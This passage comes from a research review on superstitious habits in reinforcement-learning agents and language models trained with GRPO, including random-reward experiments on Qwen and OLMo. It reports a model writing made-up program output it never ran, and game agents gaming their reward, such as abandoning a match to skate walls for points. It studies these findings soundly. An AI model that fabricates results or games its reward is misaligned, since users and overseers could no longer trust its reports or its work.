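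However, the learner has to estimate h. In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) note that the method gives no credit to actions that have no effect, but ask how a learner can estimate these probabilities from limited data. In the coincidence count, 31 useless features have a perfect record after five successes. A learner that simply counts would estimate h as 1 for each of them, and since π is 0.5, each would get a credit of 0.5. Hindsight credit therefore protects against superstition only after the learner has seen enough successes, which takes longer when rewards are rare.

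Looking back from the final state causes another problem for language models. The final state of an answer is its full text, which includes every word the model wrote, so h is 1 for every word, useful or not. COCOA, a later method, looks back from a description of the rewarding event instead. According to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), it reduces this kind of spurious credit.

Mesnard and colleagues include hindsight information in the baseline. In their example, Alice plays football badly, but an unfamiliar teammate, Megan, turns out to be excellent and wins the game. If a win earns +1, a loss earns −1, and both were equally likely beforehand, the ordinary baseline is 0 and everything Alice did gets a credit of +1. A baseline that accounts for Megan's skill is close to +1, so Alice's credit is close to zero. They prove that such a baseline adds no bias and never makes the advantage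 estimates noisier, provided the extra information is independent of the learner's own action. The baseline can therefore use Megan's skill but not the state of the game after Alice's pass, which depends on what Alice did.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) introduces a small task that includes a direct test for superstition. The first action leads either to a "skill" branch, where the last action decides the reward, or to a "luck" branch, where a coin toss decides it. The last action on the luck branch should therefore get no credit. Of the methods compared, only the ordinary advantage and the paper's own method gave it none. The paper's method was also the only one to give the first action more credit when it led to skill than when it led to luck. The method replays an episode with some actions replaced, and keeps chance events unchanged wherever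 the replay still matches the original. The experiments used small environments, where such replays are much easier than in a long software task.

Researchers have adapted these ideas to language-model agents, with some approximations. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has the language model judge its own earlier actions in light of the outcome, and acknowledges that a small model's limited reasoning may make the credit less precise. A model that wrongly judges an action useful might also keep rewarding itself for it.

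*TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) goes back to turns after which the model gave the correct answer a lower probability. The agent tries a different continuation from the same point, and the training program compares the final results. Across seven question-answering benchmarks and three models, this method had higher average accuracy than every method it was compared with. But the probability of the correct answer doesn't directly measure a turn's effect, and Zhang argues that scores like this should count as proxies until someone has checked them against real interventions.

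### How fast a habit should fade

Once a habit has formed, the simplest theory of how it fades uses the same kind of rule that formed it. The learner keeps an estimate V of the reward it expects, and after each trial moves it a tenth of the way towards the reward it got:

V becomes V + 0.1 × (r − V)

When reward stops, V falls by a tenth on each trial. Suppose the learner gives up the action once V falls to 0.1 or below. If the action was always rewarded, V starts at 1.0 and the learner gives up after 22 trials. If it was rewarded half the time, V starts at about 0.5 and the learner gives up after 16. This is the opposite of the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

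Another kind of learner asks whether the world has changed. If reward used to come with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If reward has stopped for good, the same run is certain. A learner that gives up when the second explanation fits at least 20 times better than the first needs enough failures to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 1/20. These are the results of both calculations:

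| Chance of reward in training | Failures needed, prediction-error rule | Failures needed, change test at 20 to 1 | Rewards missed by then, change test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 (already at the threshold) | 29 | 2.9 |

The change test produces the effect seen in animals. It also keeps the number of missed rewards before quitting roughly constant when reward is rare, much as in the pigeon experiments. But it predicts quitting far too soon, since the pigeons missed about 50 meals before they stopped.

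*Reconceptualized Associative Learning* describes a more realistic version that isn't given the old probability. It keeps a running estimate and looks for a past point where that estimate began to differ from the current one. Because the current estimate still includes the training trials, changes take longer to detect. With a threshold of 100 to 1, simulations of this version reproduced the way pigeons' persistence grows as reward becomes rarer.

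The prediction also depends on whether the learner tracks time or counts trials. In a study by Sanderson and colleagues, mice were equally quick to stop responding after two schedules with the same reward per minute, which fits a test based on time better than one based on trials.

Change detection could also explain why extinction leaves the old habit intact. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* argues that an abrupt change leads an animal to infer a new situation and store a separate memory for it. Fear did return less in rats whose shocks tapered off than in rats whose shocks stopped at once. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* likewise explains the partial reinforcement effect as a shift in the learner's beliefs about which situation it is in.

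Both kinds of learner respond to the loss of reward, but a superstitious learner may never experience that loss. To discover that its action doesn't produce the reward, it has to sometimes omit the action and compare the results.

### Why losing all reward doesn't extinguish a habit under GRPO

An animal that stopped receiving rewards would eventually stop responding. But if a grading program broke and gave every answer a zero, a model training with GRPO would not change, and would keep its useless sentences, because groups with equal rewards produce no update.

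The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a problem is too hard or too easy. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the share of groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and so can change the model:

1 − μᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

Here μ is the model's success rate on the problem and N is the number of answers in a group. With sixteen answers, the formula gives these values:

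| Success rate | Groups that can change the model |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.5 | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 15% |

A model that solves a problem 99% of the time therefore gets as few chances to unlearn a habit on that problem as a model that solves it 1% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that groups with equal rewards are common even when the grader makes no mistakes. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups, but a discarded group can't weaken a habit either.

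Other learning rules react to the loss of reward, but they don't always extinguish the habit. With a fixed baseline of 0.5, every unrewarded action has an advantage of −0.5, so taking it makes it less likely, whether it is the habit or an alternative. In ten typical choices, a two-action softmax learner that follows its habit 90% of the time follows it nine times, and each time the habit's lead over the alternative shrinks by 0.1 units. The one time it chooses the alternative, the lead grows by 0.9. These changes cancel out, so the habit drifts at random instead of fading.

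A learned value function, which predicts the reward from the current situation, can also serve as the baseline. If it predicts 0.8 when reward stops, every action at first earns less than the baseline, so each update makes the action just taken less likely. The updates shrink as the prediction falls to zero. They also cancel out on average, as long as the baseline is the same for both actions. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), learned value functions take a lot of computing resources at the scale of language models and can be unstable.

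A learner that keeps a separate value for each action loses its preference for a habit that goes unrewarded. If it values the habit at 0.8 and the alternative at 0.5, five unrewarded tries with the prediction-error rule lower the habit's value to 0.47, and the learner switches to the alternative.

Penalties can make GRPO update the model again when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose all sixteen answers are wrong, but four contain the useless sentence and lose 0.01 points for it. The rewards now differ, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives those four answers an advantage of about −1.73. A penalty of a full point would have practically the same effect. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the differences in correctness would far outweigh the 0.01-point penalty. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would also keep the penalty's effect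 small.

Training on other tasks can change a habit too, because the same parameters produce all of the model's answers. If the sentence makes success less likely on problems the model sometimes solves, the model may learn to avoid it there and also write it less often on problems where every answer fails. The habit could instead spread if the sentence happens to accompany success on other problems.

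Even a group with mixed rewards doesn't help if it contains no example of the better alternative. Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem are right, but only 1% are both right and free of the useless sentence. Under Plyusov and colleagues' formula, the probability that a group changes the model without containing any of these rare answers is 49% with two answers per group, 85% with sixteen and 8% with 256. Medium-sized groups carry the greatest risk because small groups often leave the model unchanged and very large ones usually include the rare answer. When a group without the rare answer changes the model and has a positive average reward, the update tends to make that answer rarer still, so the habit becomes harder to lose.

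### When a useless action is worth keeping

None of these rules takes account of what a useless action costs. In 2009 the biologists Foster and Kokko treated superstition as a wager, which Inside Science illustrates with a mouse that hears a rustle in the grass and bets that it's a cat. Acting on a doubtful link pays if

probability that the link is real × benefit if it is > cost of acting

Suppose a cat causes one rustle in a hundred, and escaping a cat is worth 500 times the effort of a dash to the burrow. The expected benefit of running is then 0.01 × 500 = 5 times the effort, so the mouse should run every time, even though 99 dashes in 100 are wasted.

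That mouse isn't superstitious by the definition used here, because running from rustles does improve its chances. It becomes superstitious if it also runs from a sound cats never make, such as wind in the branches, because it can't tell the two sounds apart or hasn't heard enough of either. Natural selection can still favour a mouse that treats both sounds as dangerous when they are hard to tell apart and a mistake could be fatal.

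The same condition shows when a learner should drop an action. If an action always subtracts 0.01 points and would add one point if it worked, a learner should keep it only while the chance that it works is above 1%. If the action subtracts nothing, any chance above zero is enough, and no finite number of trials can prove that the chance is exactly zero. A careful learner could therefore keep a useless action forever without making a mistake, as long as the action subtracts no points.

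GRPO doesn't estimate such probabilities, but it treats actions that don't affect the reward in much the same way. On average, training makes these actions neither more nor less likely, so only chance or a side effect of other training will remove them. Pigeons use energy on every useless peck, but a useless sentence may not lower a language model's reward unless developers penalise length.

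## Simulated networks and game-playing agents

The formulas for two equally good actions leave out most of what a trained network does. A network uses the same connections for many responses, and a game-playing agent also has to move, remember and wait. Simulations can include all this while still letting the experimenter know exactly which actions affect the reward.

### Networks that received free reward

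In *Superstition in Artificial Neural Networks*, Burgos (2011, first published in 2000) tried to produce superstition in small simulated networks. He defined it as a lasting change in a behaviour on which reward does not depend. In his first two networks, signals passed one way, from inputs to outputs, and each unit connected to every unit in the next layer. Reward changed the connections by the same mechanism that had produced both Pavlovian and operant conditioning in earlier simulations, but these networks did not have to respond to receive reward.

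Free reward still changed the responses of both networks, but it affected their whole repertoire, whereas Skinner's pigeons each had a ritual of their own. Burgos got a more specific superstition from a third network, which lacked some of the connections. He thought that connections through which one response suppresses the others might have a similar effect.

Psychologists usually separate operant behaviour, which changes because of its consequences, from respondent behaviour, which a stimulus elicits. In these networks, one mechanism produced both kinds of learning, and also superstition. A change in behaviour under free reward is therefore weak evidence that the learner has linked a particular action to the reward. Burgos (2018) later abandoned the theory of reinforcement behind this work but kept the network model, which he decided had never depended on the theory.

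### Competition between activities

Staddon and Zhang (1989), in *Response Selection in Operant Learning*, had already built a model in which activities exclude one another. Each activity has a strength V, and at every step the strongest one occurs. The strengths then change as follows:

- without reward, V becomes aV + (1 − a)ε
- after a reward, V becomes aV + (1 − a)ε + bV

Here a is the fraction of an activity's strength that carries over to the next step, b is the boost from reward, and ε is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each activity. Reward boosts every activity, but the one that has just occurred gains most because it was the strongest. The sum of a and b must stay below 1, or the strengths could grow without limit.

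This is enough to reproduce several basic facts about animal learning. An activity that earns reward comes to dominate, but less so if the reward is delayed or if free rewards also arrive.

Staddon and Zhang then gave free reward at every step to four identical activities, with a at 0.9495 and b at 0.0495. One activity tended to predominate for roughly 100 to 1,000 steps before another replaced it. These stretches became much shorter when only half the steps were rewarded. This happens because, random variation aside, the equations shrink one activity's lead over another to 99.9% of its size on a rewarded step and to about 95% on an unrewarded one. A lead therefore takes about 690 steps to halve if every step is rewarded, about 26 if half are, and 13 if none are.

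Staddon and Zhang used this result against Skinner. His feedback loop works in their model, but only with almost continuous reward, and every published demonstration of superstition had used intermittent food. The preferences also disappear eventually, unlike the permanent fixation on one of two equal actions that the linear rule produces. In this model, a lower reward rate means less superstition. Staddon and Zhang list the partial reinforcement extinction effect among the facts the model does not explain.

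Breland and Breland offered another source for useless behaviour in 1961, when they reported that animals trained to do something for food often drifted into other actions. A raccoon that had learned to put a wooden egg on a chute began "washing" the egg between its paws, although this delayed its food. Burgos recounts that the Brelands saw similar misbehaviour in chickens and pigs.

In the model, such an instinctive activity has an a of 0.95 and a b of 0.04, compared with 0.45 and 0.2 for ordinary ones. Without reward, both kinds have an average strength of 0.5. If reward came at every step, the instinctive activity would climb to 2.5 and the ordinary ones only to 0.79, because the instinctive one retains more of each boost. When Staddon and Zhang rewarded one ordinary activity every time it occurred, it dominated at first, but the instinctive activity then overtook it without needing to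 be accidentally paired with reward. This result fits the shared foraging movements that Timberlake and Lucas saw, although Staddon and Zhang chose a and b to suit the behaviour and didn't measure them in animals.

### An agent that waited in a corner

The best-known report of superstition in a deep reinforcement learning agent is *"Superstition" in the Network*, by Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019). They used A2C, an actor-critic method in which one part of the network chooses actions and another learns the value function that serves as the baseline. They trained five agents for five million frames on each environment, using four games designed to mislead a learner. They compared the agents with six planning programs, which could simulate the results of their actions but had only 40 milliseconds to choose each move.

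| Game | Trap | What the trained agent did | Average score | Best planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins (three levels) | A nearby path holds fewer coins than a distant one, and taking either closes off the other | Took the better path on the smaller levels, the nearer path on the largest | 5.0, 3.79, 2.0 | 5.0, 4.0, 4.0 |
| WaferThinMints | Each mint earns a point, but the tenth kills the player and costs 20 | Rushed to the first mints, then tried to avoid the rest | −6.21 | 8.75 |
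| Flower | Flowers gain value the longer they grow | Became so quick at collecting them that they had no time to grow | 228.86 | 604.99 |
| Invest | Paying a banker costs points at once and returns more later | Used only the banker with the shortest delay | 69.6 | 190.12 |

In the first three games, the agent failed because it took points from coins, mints and flowers at the expense of larger rewards. Those items do earn points, so "superstition" is mostly the wrong word. The agent had also not finished learning WaferThinMints when training stopped.

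In the game Invest, the Green Banker takes three points and returns five after 30 game ticks. In all five training runs, the agent gave this banker points, ran to a far corner of the board and waited there. When the banker reappeared, the agent ran back, invested again and returned to the same corner. Some agents always used the top corner and others the bottom one. These trips lowered their scores, because waiting beside the banker would have let them reinvest sooner.

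Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the agent happened to wander into the corner after investing and was there when the points arrived. The agent had to keep investing to get the payout, but little in its training discouraged the walk to the corner.

Bontrager and colleagues also noticed that the walk took about as long as the payout. Reaching the corner was therefore a good sign that points were about to arrive, and the agent may have been using its position to time the payout. This could have helped it discover that paying the banker was worthwhile. Early in training, the agents had learned to avoid all three bankers because each payment brought an immediate loss, and they went back to the Green one only after they could predict its payout. Bontrager and colleagues think a larger board might have led the agent to use the slower bankers too.

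The walk still counts as a superstition by the definition used here, since it does nothing to produce the payout and past reward appears to have established it. But coincidence alone doesn't explain well why the routine appeared in all five runs. The choice of corner may have been luck, while the size of the board made some corner attractive. Making the payout delay random would help to separate the two explanations, because a walk of fixed length would then be an unreliable way to time the payout. Bontrager and colleagues mention random delays only as a way to make the game harder.

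*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes agents trained to play a team sports game. The agents shared every reward and penalty with their teammates, so an agent could receive points for something another player had done. The developers considered such agents "susceptible to superstition" and trained them on larger batches of experience to prevent it, which should help if the effects of coincidental rewards average out. When the developers tried rewarding agents for skating on the walls, the agents stopped playing the match and skated, but this was not superstition because the skating did earn the reward.

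### Habits that come from success

An agent can also learn to rely on a false cue because it has become good at its task. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits* (2023). In their main example, a small maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start that shows which of two goals at the far end is the right one. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for every step. The agent always sees its own location but sees the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the color.

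1. At first the agent moves almost at random. Its location says little about which signal it saw, so it needs to remember the signal.
2. It then finds a short route to each goal, and settles on the upper row after a green signal and the lower row after a purple one.
3. From then on, whenever it is in the upper row, the signal was green. Its location now predicts the right goal as well as the signal does.
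4. New training data comes only from these two routes. Nothing in it penalises the network for ignoring the signal, so the network gradually stops using it.
5. The experimenters put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip into the other row. The agent carries on by location and heads for the wrong goal.

The formal definition compares what the agent experiences with what would happen if someone placed it in a situation from outside. Let Φ(s) be the part of the situation s that the agent pays attention to, such as its location. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some situation and action a,

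R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the probability of what comes next. The term "do" means setting those features by intervention and considering every situation that shares them, including ones the agent never visits. On its usual routes, the agent always gets +1 at the green goal. If someone simply put it there, it could get +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and report the drop in performance as learning curves averaged over 10 runs. Scores in both the icy maze and the ordinary maze rose at first, but those in the icy maze fell once the agents had settled on their routes. In the worst case under the maze's rules, an agent that relies on location alone gets −1 at the end instead of the maximum of +1 it used to get.

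They also checked whether the network ignored the signal by swapping green for purple in its stored observations and measuring how much its choices changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap strongly affected its choices near the end of the upper row. By 100,000 steps that effect had vanished, and the signal mattered only at the start.

Varied experience helped prevent the drop in performance. DQN, which trains on stored data from earlier policies, kept working on the ice when it stored 100,000 past experiences but got worse when it stored only the latest 10,000. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the drop in this maze, but not in another task where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door.

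In this account, the agents stopped visiting the places where their cue would fail because they were succeeding nearly every time, not because reward was rare. The people who won on 90% of their keypress attempts were in a similar position.

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, returned to the key-and-door task and found that the baseline matters. An agent that always starts near the key will always have it by the time it reaches the last cell before the door, so it can learn to go right there without checking. Going right with the key earns 1 and going right without it earns 0. If the learning rule uses these raw values, the mistake gets no push in either direction. Subtracting the average value of being in that cell changes this:

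| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of having the key in the last cell | Advantage of going right with the key | Advantage of going right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | +0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | +0.006 | −0.994 |

As the agent improves, its usual successes hardly change the policy, while a rare mistake counts for almost a full point. PPO agents trained this way did well when Suau started them at the door end without the key, but agents trained on raw values did badly. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, as most versions of PPO do, removed the benefit in this task. Suau suspects that this is why PPO had failed in the earlier experiments. Larger batches helped the agents trained on raw values in two of the three mazes.

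Suau did not test GRPO's kind of rescaling. He and his colleagues designed their three small mazes to expose the problem, and he draws no conclusions about anything more complex.

Later work traces a related trap to how networks store information. When a network must represent more features than it has dimensions, the features overlap, and those that occur together can interfere with each other. An agent's own behaviour affects which features occur together. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two networks received each feature equally often but in different combinations. Both encoded the features almost as well as possible, with an error of about 0.5802 against a minimum of 0.58. Yet the difference in return between two behaviours was −0.496 for one network and +1.496 for the other. In agents trained with PPO on reward alone, initial preferences could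 sustain such differences. The trap involves worse actions rather than useless ones, but it suggests why a bad habit might persist without further lucky rewards.

### Sparse and dense reward on the same task

None of these deep learning experiments changes only the sparseness of reward. To test its effect directly, researchers would keep the task fixed and vary reward rate, intermittency or feedback density, one at a time. They would count how often agents took a useless action, compare them with agents whose rewards had never been paired with that action, and then stop the rewards to see how long the action lasted. No published experiment seems to have done all of this with a deep reinforcement learning agent, though several have done part of it.

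*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares sparse-reward and dense-reward versions of the same simulated movement tasks. In the sparse version, the agent gets no reward until it has travelled a minimum distance. Discouraging redundant actions (different actions with the same effect) improved performance on the sparse tasks but made little difference on the dense ones. The paper compares scores, though, so we can't tell from the comparison whether sparse reward had left the agents with more useless movements.

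*Affective–associative two-process theory* is the closest match for persistence. It simulates the partial reinforcement extinction effect, based on an experiment with rodents. Networks trained on the same task for 240 trials, some rewarded for every correct response and others for a random half of them, and then went through 40 extinction trials without reward. The program cleared each network's activity after every trial, so any difference in persistence would have to come from learning rather than activity left over from the last failure. However, the response did earn reward during training, so the simulation tests how long a useful habit lasts.

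Another simulation, in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), varied the length of training instead. A simulated lever gave a reward half the time for between 100 and 2,000 trials, then gave none for the next 750. Varying the probability of reward while holding the length of training constant would test the effect of intermittent reward.

Extinction in deep networks can leave a habit intact, as it does in animals. *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior* (2025) trained an agent for 200 trials to find reward in the left arm of a maze under white light. The experimenters then removed the reward and changed the light to blue. The agent briefly kept going left and then lost its preference, which came back when they restored the original setting. In *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, Walther, Diekmann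 and colleagues (2021) had found that a lost preference came back only in agents with intact memory. Because the 2025 experiment changed the light when it removed the reward, it is hard to say how long the habit would have lasted if only the reward had stopped.

Researchers now have better ways to measure useless repetition. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) scores agents in small grid worlds for stereotyped movement and for returning to places they have already visited. Both scores rose in agents altered to imitate obsessive-compulsive disorder. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent acts from habit. The experimenter trains the agent to earn an outcome and then makes that outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling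 the agent. An agent that continues the trained behavior is acting from habit. Neither method depends on how sparse the reward was, so either could be used in the missing experiment.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) provides the most recent evidence on losing an outdated habit. Its agents play short text puzzles and get one reward, for escaping from a room. A familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, normally works 80% of the time. When it fails, the game responds only with "nothing", so the agent can't tell bad luck from a change in the rules. If the agent initially estimates a 5% chance that the key no longer works at all, one failure raises this to 21% and a second to 57%. Switching to the other tool, a hammer, is the better choice above about 44%, so an ideal agent tries the key twice before switching.

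Whether reinforcement learning taught the agents to switch tools depended on how often they already did so successfully. The researchers used the model before training to estimate how many groups of attempts would include at least one win with the new tool, and this estimate predicted whether the agents would learn to use it. An agent that almost never tries the hammer is rarely rewarded for using it, so it can go on using a key that no longer works.

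## Language models trained on random rewards

In 2025, several research teams trained language models with GRPO but rewarded their answers at random. This was roughly similar to Skinner's experiment with pigeons, in which food arrived at fixed intervals. In both cases, rewards did not depend on what the learner did, so ΔP was zero for every word a model could write.

However, withholding a point from a model, unlike withholding food from an animal, also makes the model less likely to repeat what it has just written. Random rewards therefore suppress behaviour by accident as often as they strengthen it.

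In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, and compared five rules for rewarding its answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each training problem. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems.

| Reward | What earned a point | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True | The right final answer | 29.1 |
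| Majority vote | The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the improvement that true rewards did. But when Shao and colleagues repeated the training on Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models, random rewards brought little improvement or made the models worse.

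### The habit that grew

When asked for the distance between two points, the Qwen model wrote a short Python program and its supposed output, 10.8166…, then correctly concluded that the distance was 3√13. The model had made up the output without running the program. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. It appeared in 65% of the model's answers before training and in as many as 95.6% during training with random rewards.

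The untrained model was right in 60.9% of the answers that contained code and 28.0% of those that didn't. To check that the code was helping, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score to 64.4%. Much of the gain from random rewards therefore seems to have come from the model writing code more often, which it already did well. A version of OLMo wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was right less often with code than without, so writing code more often would not have helped it.

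True rewards also increased code reasoning at first. It then gradually declined as the model got better at reasoning in words.

### Superstition or amplified prior?

Writing Python helped the model get the right answer, but the coin toss was equally likely to reward right and wrong answers. Python therefore did nothing to increase the training reward, yet the model came to use it more often. This increase counts as a superstition only if past rewards caused it, and the evidence for that is weaker.

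If Skinner's explanation applied, the model would write more Python because points happened to follow Python answers, and different runs would tend to pick up different habits. Training may instead have strengthened the model's existing tendencies, which researchers call priors, regardless of which answers received points. The pigeons that all ended up making the same movements at the wall raised a similar doubt about Skinner's explanation.

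Shao and colleagues also varied the probability of a random reward. At zero, the model didn't change, as expected. At 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, it eventually gained 15 to 20 points in every case, though at different speeds.

The run with the lowest reward probability is the most relevant to the question of sparse reward. The model wrote 1,024 answers per batch, and on average only one of them earned a point. GRPO strongly reinforced that answer, as it does any lone success in a group, while almost all the other groups had no effect. If the quirks of a few lucky answers had determined what the model learned, this run should have produced unusual results, but its accuracy ended up close to that of the other runs. The comparison covers only accuracy, so the model could still have picked up odd phrasing.

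### How clipping could favour common habits

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far the policy may move. In their experiments, the training program made eight updates from each batch of answers. Clipping compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the batch:

- In a rewarded answer, the program stops pushing a token up once its probability exceeds 1.2 times the original.
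- In an unrewarded answer, the program stops pushing a token down once its probability falls below 0.8 times the original.

Under a coin toss, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average as long as both operate. Above the upper limit only downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit only upward ones, so clipping tends to return a token to its original range. But the limits affect common and rare tokens differently:

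| Original probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the common token never reaches its upper limit. The rare token reaches its limit after its probability rises by less than half a percentage point. Chance rewards can therefore make common tokens more common, while clipping limits how much they can raise the probability of rare ones.

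To test this, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways. Without clipping, the model showed no meaningful improvement on average. Two of the methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which gave the model less opportunity to change. The third removed clipping from the program, and its results varied widely between runs, with some reaching high accuracy. They suggest that chance "may accidentally reinforce certain reasoning patterns" in such runs, which is very close to what Skinner proposed for his pigeons.

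Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same main settings and got the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, while those with clipping sometimes got worse. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens, and never more than 0.2%. They calculated that the ordinary random pushes were at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction to them.

That ratio doesn't rule out the clipping explanation, because a small bias in one direction accumulates over many updates while random pushes partly cancel. The conflicting experiments are a more serious problem for it.

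Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also disputed the gains in 2025. In their experiments, random rewards left performance flat under RLOO and REBEL, as one would expect, but could raise or lower it considerably under GRPO and the related method PPO. On a simple choice problem without language, GRPO favoured options that were already more likely, whereas plain REINFORCE did not. This supports the idea of an amplified prior, but it also makes any gain in accuracy partly luck, because the more likely option may not be the better one.

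### Random rewards and undecided choices

Clipping may still affect how consistently a model repeats its habits. Chen and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many outputs and low when it nearly always produces the same ones. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

They also worked out how random rewards affect a choice between two actions when there is no clipping. If the probability of one action is between 0.176 and 0.824, an update lowers entropy on average, making the choice less random. Outside that range, it raises entropy on average.

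This happens because the same change in the policy's scores has different effects at different starting probabilities. Suppose an update raises or lowers θ, the difference between the scores of two actions, by 1 with equal chance. From even odds, the probability of the first action goes to either 73% or 27%, so the policy favours one action more strongly either way. From 95%, it rises to about 98% or falls to about 88%, and the fall is much larger than the rise. Random rewards can therefore create a preference where there was hardly any, and they tend to weaken one that is almost total. This is the average effect of a single update, so any particular run can still move towards certainty.

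### Had the model seen the problems before?

A different explanation is that the model had memorised the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of them correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model could not complete any problems from a benchmark released after it.

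Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems that took five or ten steps to calculate. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues accept that clipping makes likely tokens even likelier, but argue that on MATH-500 those tokens make up memorised answers.

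However, memorisation was not the only thing that varied in the arithmetic test. The true reward gave partial credit for answers close to the right number, while the random reward was always 0 or 1, so the true reward was also finer-grained. The habits that help with word problems may also help less with long decimal calculations.

*Spurious Rewards* gives some support to the memorisation account. Random rewards raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by 10.2 points. Most of the gain from rewards unrelated to correctness disappeared on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended.

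*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the network and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also happen if the model had learned to solve it.

Part of the gain may require neither memorisation nor learning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that the untrained model would have scored higher with a better prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much better without the standard chat formatting, and that random rewards mostly brought it up to that level. Shao and colleagues raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 68.8% by putting placeholder Latin text before each problem, almost as much as the coin-toss rewards did.

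### Are strong models more likely to benefit?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that already solve most of their training problems. In their tests, a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, improved on MATH-500. Without clipping, it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, though training broke down about 50 steps later. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed to make similar gains, even though it may also have seen the test. (Shao and colleagues did see that model improve, but slowly.)

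They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a harder set of past AIME problems. Over 20 passes, its accuracy fluctuated but improved little overall. Two stronger models made steady early gains on the same problems.

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by calculating how much useful reinforcement a group of answers loses when a coin toss replaces the true reward. In a group of 16 with n right answers, the average loss is n(16 − n)/16. The loss is 4 with eight right answers and 1.75 with fourteen, so stronger models lose less.

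But n(16 − n)/16 is also the total reinforcement that true rewards would have given the right answers. On average, random rewards lose all of it, and a strong model loses less only because true rewards would have given its right answers less reinforcement. The formula may explain why strong models are steadier under random rewards, but not why they improve.

### The same coin tosses, different models

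*Probe with Participation Trophies* tests these explanations more directly, using newly generated word problems and saved versions of a single OLMo model from different points in its original training. Random rewards sometimes worked very well on versions from late in that training onwards. One version started at 13.5%, and four of its eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the other four did much worse. The average change varied a lot between neighbouring versions, from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

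Because the problems were new, the model can't have memorised their answers. The study also tested whether the gains came from training on better answers. It trained an earlier and a later version of the model on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the stored answers came from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. In one run, the later version went from 13.5% to 80.0%. Since both versions received the same rewards for the same answers, the difference must come from the models themselves.

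In another experiment, the training problems were strings of random tokens, so there was nothing to solve. When the gibberish followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction apparently brought out a way of working that the random rewards could strengthen.

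These results support the explanation that training amplified the model's prior over explanations based on memorisation or model strength. But chance still mattered a great deal, since one version of the model improved enormously in some runs and little in others. The coin tosses may have favoured different useful habits in different runs, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether they did.

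### Rewards that are only partly random

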